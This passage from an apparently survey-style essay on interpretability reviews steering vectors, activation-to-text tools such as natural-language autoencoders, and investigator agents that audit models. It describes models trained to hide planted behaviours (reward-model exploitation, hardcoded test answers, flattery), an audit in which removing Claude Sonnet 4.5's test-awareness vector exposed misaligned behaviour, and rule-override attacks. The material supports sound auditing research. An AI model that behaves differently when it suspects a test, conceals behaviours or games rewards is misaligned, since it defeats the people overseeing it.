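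The example also shows that CAA ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, a fault that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies. Subtracting $5w$ from the flattering reply at (5, 5) lowers its score from 7 to 2, a normal level for a plain reply. The same subtraction takes the activation at (2, 2) from 2.8 to −2.2, far below the score of any of the four replies. Removing the direction would give every activation a score of 0, which is also lower than either plain reply's score. A researcher could remove the direction and then add $1.4w$, which gives every activation the plain replies' average score.

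Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in 2025, automate the first step with a pipeline that extracts a vector for a trait from a description in ordinary language. Researchers can then use the dot product of this vector with the model's activations to monitor the model for the trait while it writes, or to score training examples and screen them before training. They can also add the vector during training, so that the data shifts the model's own weights less towards the trait. These uses need no new kind of vector, and linear probes could already do the monitoring and screening. Researchers would have to compare these uses with simpler options, such as asking a language model to read the training data.

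### AxBench

By 2025 there were many ways to find a steering vector but no common test of them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which might be expected to favour SAEs. Like the persona-vector pipeline, AxBench starts from a description. For each concept, a language model writes 72 responses that express it, and the model under study writes 72 ordinary ones.

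In the detection test, a method must identify which new texts express the concept. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to include the concept. A language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

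| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one vector to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
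| Linear artificial tomography (from representation engineering) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to make the desired text likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Simple differences of means beat SAE features at both detection and steering, and the more elaborate method from representation engineering did worse than either at steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the features' automatically generated labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But using labelled examples to choose features instead greatly improved only detection, and steering did not improve.

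The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered much worse. One reason may be that a direction can separate two classes well without capturing how they differ. In the earlier example, the harmful prompts were at (0, 1) and (4, 5), and the harmless ones were at (0, −1) and (4, 3). Adding the difference of means, (0, 2), to the harmless activations gives exactly the harmful ones. Adding the direction from logistic regression, (−1, 1), moves them to (−1, 0) and (3, 4). The probe gives both points the same score as the harmful prompts, but neither resembles any activation the model produced.

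Prompting has not always been the strongest baseline. When Turner and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity in OPT, prompting raised the toxicity score to 0.200 and made the text far less fluent. AxBench used different tasks, and its Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger. Prompting gets better with each generation of models, so steering methods have had to improve against a stronger baseline.

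### Better features and better training

Defenders of SAEs replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it. One feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a hair feature by the right amount made the model write coherent sentences about hair. They find the second kind by amplifying each feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measuring how much more likely the feature's associated words become. This takes one forward pass per feature.

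With the strictest filter, SAE steering on the larger Gemma model scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but only part of it comes from the filter. Their SAE scores without a filter were already 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised them by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the scores for the rival methods cover all the concepts. This matters to anyone who needs to steer towards a particular concept, because the filter may have removed it.

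*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched SAE features to tags on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, kept the best 50 matches for each site, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. These features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the original labels, so the concepts were probably easier. Easier concepts can't explain the whole gain, because SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. Surprisingly, Arad and colleagues' filter made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen still call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, where it can confirm a feature's label.

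Both replies show that AxBench understated what SAEs can do, but neither closes the gap on the original test. The fixes also take extra work. Jørgensen and Hansen need labelled data, and doing without labels is one of the main attractions of SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and that features close to a probe's direction steer about as well. Features also need different steering strengths. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try to predict the right strength from how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours', which would avoid a trial run for every feature. The rank correlation is at most 0.55 in absolute value, and on one of their models the method predicts only whether a feature can steer at all.

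Supervised vectors improved more clearly. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 combined the training objectives of a linear probe and of a vector trained on the desired text. Its steering score, averaged over four settings, was 0.543, compared with 0.098 for the probe and 0.026 for the text-based vector. This gap is weaker evidence for combining methods than it looks, because the low scores were largely due to how the methods were trained. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on AxBench, retrained the text-based vector with more tuning and varied its strength during training. Its average over the same settings rose to 0.65, higher than ReFT-r1's.

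They then changed the training objective. Their method, RePS, trains one vector to make a response with the concept more likely when the vector is present, and the ordinary response more likely when the vector's direction is removed. This raised the average score to 0.72. On Gemma 3 27B, the largest model they tried, the RePS vector scored 1.27 and prompting scored 1.55.

RePS also held up better than prompting when users told a model to ignore its rules. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about what to avoid. On Gemma 3 27B, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 for keeping to the rules while still answering well, and a RePS vector scored 0.734. The larger models were more vulnerable to this attack when the rules were enforced by a prompt, because they were also better at following the attacker's instructions. Without an attack, prompting was still better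 at suppressing a concept.

### The faults that remain

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. It measures how well each method introduces a concept and what else the method changes, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. One of them, A-PSR, learns a direction and a gate that adjusts the steering strength at each token. Its designers trained it to imitate the effect of prompting, so this progress came partly from a black-box tool.

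But no activation steering method introduced concepts more effectively than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. For most methods, side effects increased with steering strength. The side-effect total gives eleven measures equal weight, which is debatable, and the tests used only two Gemma 2 models, both small and now old.

Vectors also became less reliable in other languages. On the smaller Gemma model, a difference of means learned from English examples introduced its concept about as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. However, it reduced fluency by 0.58 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.26 in English. Prompting reduced fluency by less than 0.02 points both in English and in the other languages. Yang and colleagues also tested HyperSteer and FLAS, which train a network to turn a description of a concept into an intervention, much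 as persona vectors start from a description. In English, both introduced concepts far better than the difference of means. In the other languages, HyperSteer remained about as effective, but FLAS lost more than half of its effect.

Some side effects seem to come from the steering vector's direction. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. If only the strength mattered, reversing the vector should have made little difference. So a vector for one concept probably includes parts of other concepts, and averaging over more examples won't remove them if the concepts occur together in those examples.

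### Refinement, and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering is probably the clearest case of refinement among interpretability tools. Later methods kept the basic operation and often corrected a known fault. Scores on a shared benchmark rose from 0.24 for the difference of means to 0.72 for RePS. Attribution graphs inherited more parts from earlier tools, but no comparable benchmark measures their progress. The main reservation about steering is that its best-known practical success used few of the later refinements.

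That success was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting a vector for recognising tests raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. The researchers derived the vector from contrasting prompts, the basic approach of 2023, and SAEs did not work better. A simple vector may suit an audit because it can work with little data. Yang and colleagues found that a difference-of-means vector kept much of its effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR needed many more.

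The main confound is that the vector may have changed more than the model's awareness of being tested. Prompts that look like safety tests often involve ethical choices, so the vector could also have contained some of the model's tendency to behave well. Subtracting it would then cause some of the misbehaviour as well as reveal it, and the 8% would overstate how much the model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real. Subtracting random vectors of the same length can show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect, but it can't rule out this overlap. A better check would be to build several vectors for test recognition, each from prompts on different subjects, and see whether subtracting each one leads to the same behaviour. A vector with fewer side effects would be more useful here than a stronger one, but most of the scores that guided steering research barely measured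 side effects.

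## Do tools that describe activations in words replace the older ones?

To steer a model, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for its direction in the model's activations. With activation-to-text tools, the researcher instead starts with an activation and gets words back. If these tools were fully reliable, nobody would need to label dictionary features or train a new probe for each question. Most of these tools take one activation at a time, and they differ mainly in what researchers train.

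| Tool | What researchers train | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | A ranked list of tokens |
| Tuned lens | A linear map for each layer | A ranked list of tokens |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing, but they average gradients over many prompts | A ranked list of tokens |
| Patchscopes | Nothing | Free text |
| LatentQA | A language model, on questions with known answers | Answers to questions |
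| Activation oracle | The same, after practice at recovering text from activations | Answers to questions |
| Predictive concept decoder | An encoder and a decoder that predict the model's behaviour | A short list of concepts, and answers based on it |
| Natural-language autoencoder (NLA) | Two language models, one turning activations into text and one turning text into activations | A description of a few sentences |

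### From lists of words to answers

A language model makes its prediction by multiplying its final activation by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works reasonably well in late layers. Earlier layers tend to store information in different directions from the final layer, and the highest-scoring tokens there often make no sense.

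The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, which researchers fit so that the result matches the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens uses a different map. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, so the lens and the study of verbalizable representations are one piece of work. They measure how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final activation at that position and all later ones, $t'$, and average over a thousand prompts:

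$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the output matrix scores "the" by the first coordinate and "Texas" by the second, and the later layers on average swap the coordinates. For the activation (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "the" first, but the Jacobian lens converts the activation to (1, 3) and ranks "Texas" first.

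The tuned lens learns to match the model's output, so it tends to skip unstated intermediate steps and show the final answer. Gurnee and colleagues find it less useful than the older logit lens, which captures much of what their own newer lens does, though less reliably in early layers.

Researchers tested the Jacobian lens by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens's output just before the model answered, and when they swapped its direction for that of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Some agreement between the lens and the model's answers was inevitable, because the lens measures effects on output. In a more demanding test, they split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping along it brought the new word into the model's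 top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens therefore finds what the model can readily say, but most of an activation lies outside what it captures. In its basic form, it also covers only concepts with one-token names.

A lens ranks words instead of writing sentences, so it can't produce a false sentence, but it gives a ranking for any vector, even a meaningless one. One experiment offers some evidence that the rankings are meaningful. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the top word in several layers. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

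Patchscopes, from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts an activation into a second prompt, where a word would normally be, and lets the model continue the text. This is a form of activation patching that produces text. The logit lens amounts to a special case in which the researcher inserts the activation directly into the last layer. Patchscopes requires no training, so its output depends on how well an ordinary model can decode its own activations.

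Pan and colleagues' LatentQA trains a reader model to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations that open with an instruction to the assistant, so the correct answers are known. For example, if the instruction tells the assistant to bring up quantum mechanics, the researchers save an activation from the conversation and train the reader to answer questions about what the assistant is doing. Like a probe, the reader is trained on known labels, but it answers in sentences. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles add an earlier training stage in which the reader learns to reconstruct the text around an activation, which makes its later answers more accurate.

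Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found two problems. Rewording a question could change the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented reasons. On a question about bypassing electronic locks, one explained that users choose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds. A question gives an oracle a cue for inventing an explanation. These oracles learned from a single narrow dataset, though, so better training might reduce both problems.

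### Steinhardt's argument for training the interpreter

In predictive concept decoders, from Huang and colleagues, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a small set of active concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that set. The researchers first train the system on web text to predict the model's output from its activations, then fine-tune it on users' questions.

Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the decoders, makes the general case for such tools in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He recommends training an AI assistant at large scale on a task it can do well only by learning about a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour on and off. Researchers would also have the assistant report what it has learned in a form people can read.

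Steinhardt's argument is a reply to both Neel Nanda's team and Leo Gao. He agrees with Nanda's team that researchers need measurable tasks, and with Gao that explanations must reflect how networks combine simple parts into complex ones. But he wants the assistant, rather than a person, to have the full understanding. Such an assistant should improve as researchers add data and compute, whereas analysis by hand does not scale that way. He also offers a new justification for sparsity, writing that sparse features are good because "they are inspectable by humans", not because they solve superposition. He would be happy to replace lists of concepts with logical formulas, and to reward an assistant for how well a person performs with its help.

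The first step is probably the weakest. An assistant can often predict what a model will write next from the preceding text, so it might succeed by recovering that text from the activations while learning little else about the network. A sparse bottleneck makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because a few concepts can also summarise a text. With the bottleneck, unlike with an oracle, users can see which concepts the decoder received and distrust an answer that none of them supports.

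### How a natural-language autoencoder learns

LatentQA and activation oracles need questions with known answers. NLAs avoid this by using the activation itself as the target. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, another copy that keeps only the layers up to the one being studied, reads $z$ and predicts the activation. Training minimises

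$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's prediction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because gradients don't pass back through a choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, receives the negative of the reconstruction error as a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the better ones.

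If both vectors have length 1, the error is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Suppose the text is about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the verbalizer writes three descriptions. The following numbers are invented.

| Description | Cosine | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the Joseon dynasty | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Records of the Joseon dynasty, mentioning King Jungjong | 0.82 | −0.36 |
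| A soup recipe | 0.10 | −1.80 |

If the text never mentions Jungjong, the second description is false. It still gets the highest reward, because his name moves the reconstruction slightly closer to the activation. Real NLAs make similar mistakes, such as naming a king from the right dynasty who does not appear in the text.

The training objective doesn't require readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. So they first train both parts of the NLA on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. After this step, the NLA explains 30% to 40% of the variance in activations. Reinforcement learning raises that to between 60% and 80%, with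 a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style. An NLA's fluency comes largely from imitating Claude's guesses, so it isn't evidence that a description is true.

### Checking for invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 break descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text the model was reading. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the topic. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction kept improving. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for identifying individual false claims. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes.

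They also tested whether the two halves of the NLA shared a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Jakkli and colleagues (2026) raised a different worry, text inversion, in which a tool could recover the text from an activation and then only comment on that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good test. It used three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The prompt was identical for all three, but the verbalizer gave three different answers, so some of what it reported must have come from information in the activations beyond the prompt's text.

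In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess when a book was written, a blogger's age or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions brought out knowledge that the model had but did not use when asked directly. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may gain little from the descriptions.

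None of these checks tests whether a description correctly explains why the model did something, which is what an auditor most wants to know. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't settle that question. They imagine a description with two parts. The first says that the state responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, someone could replace the second with a false purpose, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

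This seems right about the training signal, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence from interventions. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the NLA's description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. The edit might simply have pushed the model towards the word "mouse", but a second experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit named no number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but point out that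 it could represent the instructions rather than a belief about the reward. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

A small experiment supports the distinction between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a description that differed by one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that second result is hard to tell from chance. The study is a draft and covers a single natural language autoencoder (NLA). It also treats the NLA's own description as correct, although such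 descriptions often contain errors, so the 60.2% figure may be too low.

To make the descriptions more accurate, Bazzani and Mossing added a language-model judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained this way wrote "likely university setting". Using the judge only for a short final phase made claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. But the judge checks claims against the text and its likely continuations, and is instructed neither to reward nor to penalise claims about the model's inner state, so it doesn't solve an auditor's main problem.

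Longer training didn't solve the problem either. All of Bazzani and Mossing's main scores improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for dating a book and less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. A verbalizer has room for only a few sentences, so details that help the reconstructor may take the place of details that would help a person.

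### Why the older tools are still needed

NLAs reuse many parts of earlier tools. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word, as in Patchscopes, and the objective is a reconstruction loss, like that of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name HyperSteer, which turns descriptions into steering vectors, as the closest precedent for the reconstructor. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform that hosts interpretability tools, describes NLAs as building on the work of Pan, Karvonen, Huang and their colleagues. Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. That several people reached similar designs separately suggests that earlier work had already supplied most of the parts.

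Unlike SAEs, NLAs have no fixed dictionary. They can therefore express ideas for which an SAE has no feature, and nobody has to work out a label from example texts. But a dictionary feature keeps its identity from one prompt to the next, so researchers can count how often it appears and compare prompts, whereas an NLA may word the same idea differently each time. Researchers can also calculate how a linear probe's or an SAE's score follows from the activation, but they can't trace an NLA's description back to the activation in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that a verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain.

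The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, considers this close to disqualifying. When one opaque model describes another, yogesh argues, researchers don't learn how the second one works, and a safety team might act on thoughts that the first one made up. The first objection is hard to answer, because NLAs don't show how a model combines representations across layers or which algorithm it runs. The risk of acting on made-up thoughts depends on whether researchers check the descriptions, and in the published cases they did. When Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, which led the researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested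 that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

In such cases, the NLA replaces the slow early stage in which a researcher reads through features looking for an idea, but the researcher still needs older tools to confirm it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the NLA this way. They also report that agents with an NLA solved an auditing game in which SAEs did not reliably help, so NLAs may replace older tools for generating hypotheses.

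The computation NLAs require also limits how far they can replace older tools. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so its designers consider it impractical for whole transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, let alone a training run. Probes and SAEs could plausibly run at that scale. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over many tokens and describing the result. This made it easier to detect that a model was fabricating information over a long passage, but harder to find a secret word that appeared mainly at one position.

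Training also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. But researchers can reuse a trained NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA loses little explained variance when researchers apply it to lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model.

The advice to confirm every finding with another method is hardest to follow where NLAs would be most useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether NLAs detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They steered the model towards and away from that suspicion, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The NLA's reports generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. They add that the truth about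 hidden goals is known only for models in which researchers planted the goal.

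## Do investigator agents gain from having several tools?

When researchers confirm a natural-language description with an attribution graph, they decide when to switch tools. An investigator agent, which is a language model with a set of tools, can make that decision instead. It forms a hypothesis about the model under study (the target), for instance that the target flatters its users. It then calls a tool that might produce evidence, perhaps by sending the target a bad poem and asking for an opinion. After reading the result, it keeps or revises the hypothesis and chooses the next call. It repeats these steps until it reaches its limit on turns or tokens, then reports its conclusions.

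Investigator agents are a good place to see whether interpretability tools combine, because an agent can take a lead from one tool and test it with another. They also make a tool's uplift easy to measure, because researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, whereas a person who has learned the answer can't investigate the same model again. If an agent finds a planted behaviour in 4 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 9 of 16 with chat and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the SAE's uplift is about 31 percentage points.

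### From human teams to agents

MAIA, from 2024, was an early agent of this kind for image models. A vision-language model wrote short programs that called tools to find the photographs a unit responds to most, generate new images from a description, or edit an image and measure the unit's response again. The model used the photographs to form a hypothesis and the generated and edited images to test it. MAIA's designers reported that its descriptions of units were comparable to those of human experts.

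People did the first investigations of hidden behaviours in language models. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden tendency to exploit errors in the models that score answers during training, and four teams tried to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This comparison can't isolate the value of interpretability, because the training data contained strong clues.

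Later that year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same model to agents. A single investigation found the hidden objective only 13% of the time, but an agent that pooled the findings of many parallel investigations succeeded 42% of the time. Some gain from pooling is to be expected. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of finding the answer, the probability that at least one of $n$ runs finds it is

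$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which for $p = 0.13$ and ten runs is about 75%. The pooling agent still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and runs of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain should be smaller. Pooling improves results through extra effort, without any new tool. A fair test of a tool therefore has to hold effort constant.

### AuditBench

Finding out which tools are useful in general requires more than one model with one hidden objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts.

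The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that has it. These models often confessed when asked, which a competent deceiver would not do, so the researchers trained them to stop. For half the models they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates replies that don't reveal the behaviour. For the other half they used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalises confessions. The 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, gave 56 models.

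The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 configurations had 896 runs, 16 per model, but these covered only 14 behaviours.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
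|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded (the target continues raw text outside the chat format) | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded (the target writes the user's message) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded (the target must continue a reply that someone else began) | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
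| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs per call, and the agent receives all the target's responses. The best tools in the benchmark are therefore black-box tools that use a second model. Part of their advantage may come from extra computation, since the second model's tokens do not count towards the agent's limit of 25,000.

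The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles (which answer questions about activations) and two steering vectors. One vector pointed from dishonest replies to honest ones, and the other from ordinary reply openings to ones that tend to elicit a confession. Activation oracles and the confession vector did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little, regardless of how the researchers had trained the target.

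The effect of white-box tools as a group depended on how the model being investigated was trained. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models trained on transcripts and then with SFT, it stayed at about 34%. When KTO was used instead of SFT, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained models.

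The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on how the model was trained. Agents using it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO, probably because asking a model for raw text makes it produce text like its training documents. Since each type of training accounts for a quarter of the models, the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on transcript models. On transcript models with KTO, the hardest type, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Nobody knows which type most resembles a future model that has learned to hide something, so the overall ranking of tools is less informative than it seems.

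SAEs clearly helped in one case. A model trained on documents argued against regulation whenever someone asked about specific AI laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. This model was also one of the 12 used to choose the filter that decides which SAE features the agent sees, so the SAE result may be somewhat inflated.

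The design also limited how the agent could use most white-box tools. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle each returned a fixed report on 50 general prompts. An agent investigating a possible bias about AI laws could not check which features were active when the target discussed such a law, and could only go back to chatting with the target. These results therefore provide little evidence about agents that can use white-box tools to test their own hypotheses.

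### Why a useful tool may not help an agent

Real agents did worse with several of the tools, although an ideal investigator would never do worse with an extra tool because it could ignore it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Agents often don't use the tools they have, or use them badly. When text completion was available without scaffolding, the agent never called it in two thirds of runs. The scaffolded version reliably exposes certain behaviours, but without scaffolding the agent found them in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, the agent often made the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

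A tool can also distract the agent from a method that works. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with Petri used those questions to pursue its ideas, such as self-preservation, which were unrelated to the planted behaviour. The honesty vector was worse, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and agents then investigated those faults. On document models with SFT, where most tools helped, agents did 5 points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

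Finally, an agent may have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target hardcoded the answers to test cases when it couldn't solve a programming problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model described it growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy. It is much easier to recognise that a clue fits a behaviour you already know about than to work out the behaviour from the clue.

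More capable agents would probably reduce all three problems. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. But a stronger agent should also do better with plain chat, so its gain from tools may not be larger.

### CHIVE: explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model on one odd behaviour tends to leave traces in its activations that a naturally trained model might not have. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) therefore tests tools on behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Its pipeline, CHIVE, runs a target model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. A language model flags surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

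In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`. The original names had apparently misled the model about what the arithmetic does.

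Each of these experiments yields a question with a known answer, which is whether a given edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues kept only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. A predictor agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. In the tool conditions, it could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE up to five times. Unlike the agent in AuditBench, it could choose which parts of the conversation to examine.

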